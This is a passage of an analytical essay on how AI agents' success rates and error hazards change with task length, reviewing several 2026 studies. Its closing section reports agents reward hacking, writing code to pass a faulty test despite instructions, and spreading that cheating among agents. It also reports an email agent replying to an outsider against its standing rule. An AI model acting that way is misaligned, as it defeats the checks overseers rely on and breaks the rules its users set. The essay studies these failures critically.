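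Errors in measuring task lengths may account for part of the apparent fall in Opus 4.6's hazard rate. Its 80 percent horizon is only about 0.10 times its 50 percent horizon, which seems to be strong evidence against a constant hazard rate, but errors in the task lengths would flatten the curve even if the rate were constant. With METR's correction for such errors, the Weibull horizons are 6 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and 1 hour 14 minutes at 80 percent. The ratio is then 0.18, which raises k from about 0.5 to 0.66.

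The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range, it rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This alone will make a hazard rate per human minute vary.

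More very short and very long tasks would help separate the curves. On three-minute tasks, the constant-hazard curve in the table gives 97 percent success, METR's curve 95 percent and the Weibull curve 89 percent. A few hundred unrelated tasks of this length could distinguish the Weibull curve from the other two. On 32-hour tasks, the Weibull curve gives 0.4 percent and METR's curve 3 percent, but timing a person on each task would take most of a work week.

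Even a precise curve wouldn't show that the hazard rate falls during a run, because METR compares short tasks with different, longer ones. To measure the hazard rate within runs, researchers would have to record when each run first makes an error it can't recover from. They could also lengthen a task by adding more steps of the same kind and have agents attempt each version many times.

### What pooling does to the curve

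A falling hazard rate can appear simply because the average mixes easy and hard tasks. This would happen if an agent erred on 0.1 percent of steps in easy tasks and 5 percent in hard ones, no error could be repaired, and half the tasks at every length were easy.

| Steps | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average | Projected from the 10-step average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 60% | 79% | 79% |
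| 40 | 96% | 13% | 54% | 40% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.6% | 46% | 10% |

Both kinds of task have a constant hazard rate, but the average success rate falls much more slowly than the baseline formula predicts. Nearly all runs on the hard tasks have failed by step 100, so the average hazard rate among the surviving runs is close to that of the easy tasks. GPT-5 always solved a third of METR's tasks of similar length and never solved another third, which shows that METR's tasks are a mixture of this sort. Combining results from different models also makes the average success rate fall more slowly.

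### Correlated errors

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) concluded the opposite, that success falls faster than the baseline. They tested 10 open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, in 23,392 runs. Short tasks take a person up to 5 minutes, medium tasks 5 to 30 minutes, long tasks 30 minutes to 2 hours, and very long tasks at least 2 hours.

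Khanal and colleagues' main example is Qwen3 30B, which solved 75.8 percent of short tasks. If long tasks are treated as four times as long as short ones, the predicted success rate is 0.758^4, or 33.0 percent, but the model solved only 22.2 percent. They attribute the difference to positively correlated errors, meaning that an agent that makes one mistake becomes more likely to make another.

Such a correlation would have the opposite effect, because it clusters errors in fewer runs. Suppose an agent errs on 5 percent of steps overall. If its errors are independent, 36 percent of 20-step runs contain no error. If instead half of all errors are followed by another error, and the overall rate is still 5 percent, the error rate after a correct step must be only 2.6 percent, and 57 percent of runs contain no error.

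The paper's appendix correctly shows that correlation increases the variance of the number of errors, but wrongly concludes that it makes error-free runs rarer. In a two-step task where each step fails 10 percent of the time and both always fail together, 90 percent of runs succeed, compared with 81 percent if the failures were independent. The appendix's formula gives at most 75 percent.

A decline faster than the baseline must therefore have another cause. The hazard rate may rise before the first mistake, the steps of longer tasks may be harder, or agents may repair fewer of their errors in longer runs. Some of Khanal and colleagues' results suggest that the steps are harder. GLM-4.5 Air failed to finish even the first subtask in 1 percent of its runs on short tasks and 25 percent of its runs on very long ones. Each run also had a fixed limit on steps and input text, and longer tasks were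 more likely to reach it.

It isn't clear that there is a faster decline to explain. Applying the same fourfold projection to all ten models gives the following results.

| Model | Short tasks | Projected for long tasks | Actual, long tasks | Actual, very long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 78.8% | 79.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
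| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 42.6% | 44.4% | 51.5% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31.1% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 8.1% |

Eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than projected, and Qwen3 30B did better on very long tasks than on long ones. The fourfold ratio roughly matches the number of steps in the software tasks. By human time, long tasks are at least six times as long as short ones, which would lower the prediction for Qwen3 30B to 19 percent or less, below its actual 22.2 percent. Pooling also makes the decline look slower, so these averages don't show whether the hazard rate rises or falls within a run.

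The number of steps explains some differences between kinds of work. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may require 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks that take a person just as long. Between short and very long tasks, the average score with partial credit fell from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing and from 0.90 to 0.44 for software engineering.

### Controlling the number of steps

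In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) controlled the number of steps. In one task, the agent follows a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with 2 or 4 links, 87 percent of the time with 8, and 13 percent with 16. If the chance of error at each link were constant, 87 percent at 8 links would imply about 76 percent at 16, so the much lower result suggests a rising hazard rate. But each percentage seems to come from only about 15 runs. Most of the nine models tested are also old or small, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

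In the study's longer runs, accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last. This doesn't establish a rising hazard rate, because these averages include steps taken after the first mistake. An agent that continues from a wrong state may keep getting wrong results.

The study's projections for other benchmarks are unreliable. Mittal states a mean reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42 percent success at 8 steps and 24 percent at 100. But compounding 0.61 gives about 2 percent at 8 steps and nearly zero at 100. The published figures may be averages of separate projections for each model and task. A few nearly perfect combinations would then keep the average high at any length, just as the easy tasks did in the example above.

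Mittal's models' success rates fell faster with task length when the context kept less of the history. Shortening the context may have removed information the models needed to keep their place. Serval's counting experiment and the MD5 runs showed how an agent can lose its place when its state isn't explicit.

### How agents go wrong

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs of agents based on GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models, on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or by combining several tasks into one. Success rates fell sharply beyond a certain length, which differed greatly between the four settings. Part of the drop is arithmetic, since an agent that completes each of three independent tasks 70 percent of the time completes all three only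 34 percent of the time.

They sorted the failures into seven kinds:

- **Environment:** the agent misses a change or an error message, such as a refused command.
- **Instruction:** it misunderstands the request.
- **Planning:** it chooses a bad order, such as deleting a backup before the copy is finished.
- **Accumulated error:** it builds on an earlier mistake, such as a table that wrongly includes deleted records.
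- **False assumption:** it acts on a belief it hasn't checked.
- **Forgetting:** it ignores a constraint that is still in its context.
- **Memory limit:** the information is no longer in its context.

Wang and colleagues attribute the first four kinds, which made up 72.5 percent of failures, to the process of carrying out a task, and the other three, which made up 27.5 percent, to the agent's design. A language model assigned the labels. Its labels closely matched a human expert's on a sample of 40 runs, but two experts' labels matched each other somewhat less closely, so the exact shares are uncertain.

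Among the categories of agent failure, only accumulated error is compounding error in the narrow sense, where one mistake makes the next more likely. A longer task also gives the agent more chances to misread a page or make a bad plan, even if earlier mistakes don't affect later ones. But one failure can belong to several categories, and a bad plan early in a run can cause many of the later errors.

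Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, compared the state implied by an agent's actions with the true state of the task. They found that agents kept taking valid actions after their beliefs about the task had become wrong. For example, an agent might issue a valid refund command for the wrong order, which a format check wouldn't catch. Errors also came in clusters, but in simulated household tasks, agents often recovered from wrong beliefs.

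### What carries over from imitation

Companies also train agents by reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from states they reached themselves. This removes the mismatch behind behavior cloning's quadratic bound, at least on tasks like those in training. The agents also don't have to match an expert's every choice, so it matters less whether they can represent the expert.

The consequences of a mistake still matter, however the agent was trained. In DAgger's analysis the expert takes over after a mistake, but an agent working alone has to recover without help. Tests and saved versions of files make recovery possible in programming, but they don't help after an agent has sent a confidential email or deleted the only copy of a database. Two agents with the same error rate can therefore differ greatly in reliability if their work involves different actions.

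Reinforcement learning also has difficulty with long tasks, because a model learns little from a reward given only at the end if almost none of its attempts succeed. It also requires a way to judge the result. Newsroom America reports that this training has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where programs can check answers, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. According to METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. This could be because such work is hard to reward in training, but the task may be hard for other reasons.

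Giving an agent memory doesn't automatically help. Khanal and colleagues gave models a notepad whose contents appeared in the prompt at every step. The notepad didn't improve any model's average score on the longer tasks, and it lowered the scores of six. The models were using an unfamiliar tool, and writing notes used up steps and space in the context. An agent trained to keep notes might do better.

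### Conduct over long runs

Success rates don't show whether an agent followed the rules. METR has people review suspicious runs for cheating and changes the scores where necessary, but a run can also break a rule that has nothing to do with the score. As in the baseline, a longer run gives the agent more chances to break a rule, and completing the task afterwards doesn't undo that.

Wang and colleagues describe a case from an earlier study, *Agents of Chaos*, in which an agent that managed email was told never to reply to anyone outside the organization. After hundreds of turns of routine internal mail, it replied to a polite message from an outsider, even though the instruction was still in its context. One case can't show how often this happens or whether the length of the run caused it. A direct test would present the same outside message at turn 10 and at turn 500 in many runs, with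 the instruction always in context.

The evidence is better on how agents respond when others break rules. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents solved programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but agents could report the fault instead.

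In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. When agents could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of the agents who saw the rejected cheats still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

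These results concern the influence of other agents, so they don't directly measure how an agent's own errors build up. Vaid came closer by showing agents the same cheat either as a teammate's work or as their own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied it when it was shown as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 did when it was shown as their own. The second result resembles self-conditioning, but the cheat also gave the agents working code for a test that couldn't be passed without cheating. They may have copied a useful method rather than continued a pattern of bad behavior.

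Cheating could carry over from one problem to the next. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. Most of the effect therefore depended on the earlier conversation.

Cheating can spread beyond one conversation when agents share work. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how cheating spread among agents through a shared library of accepted proofs. In Vaid's experiments, an honest agent's warning about the faulty test sharply reduced cheating if it came before the system had accepted a cheat. When the same warning came afterward, 82 percent of agents still cheated.
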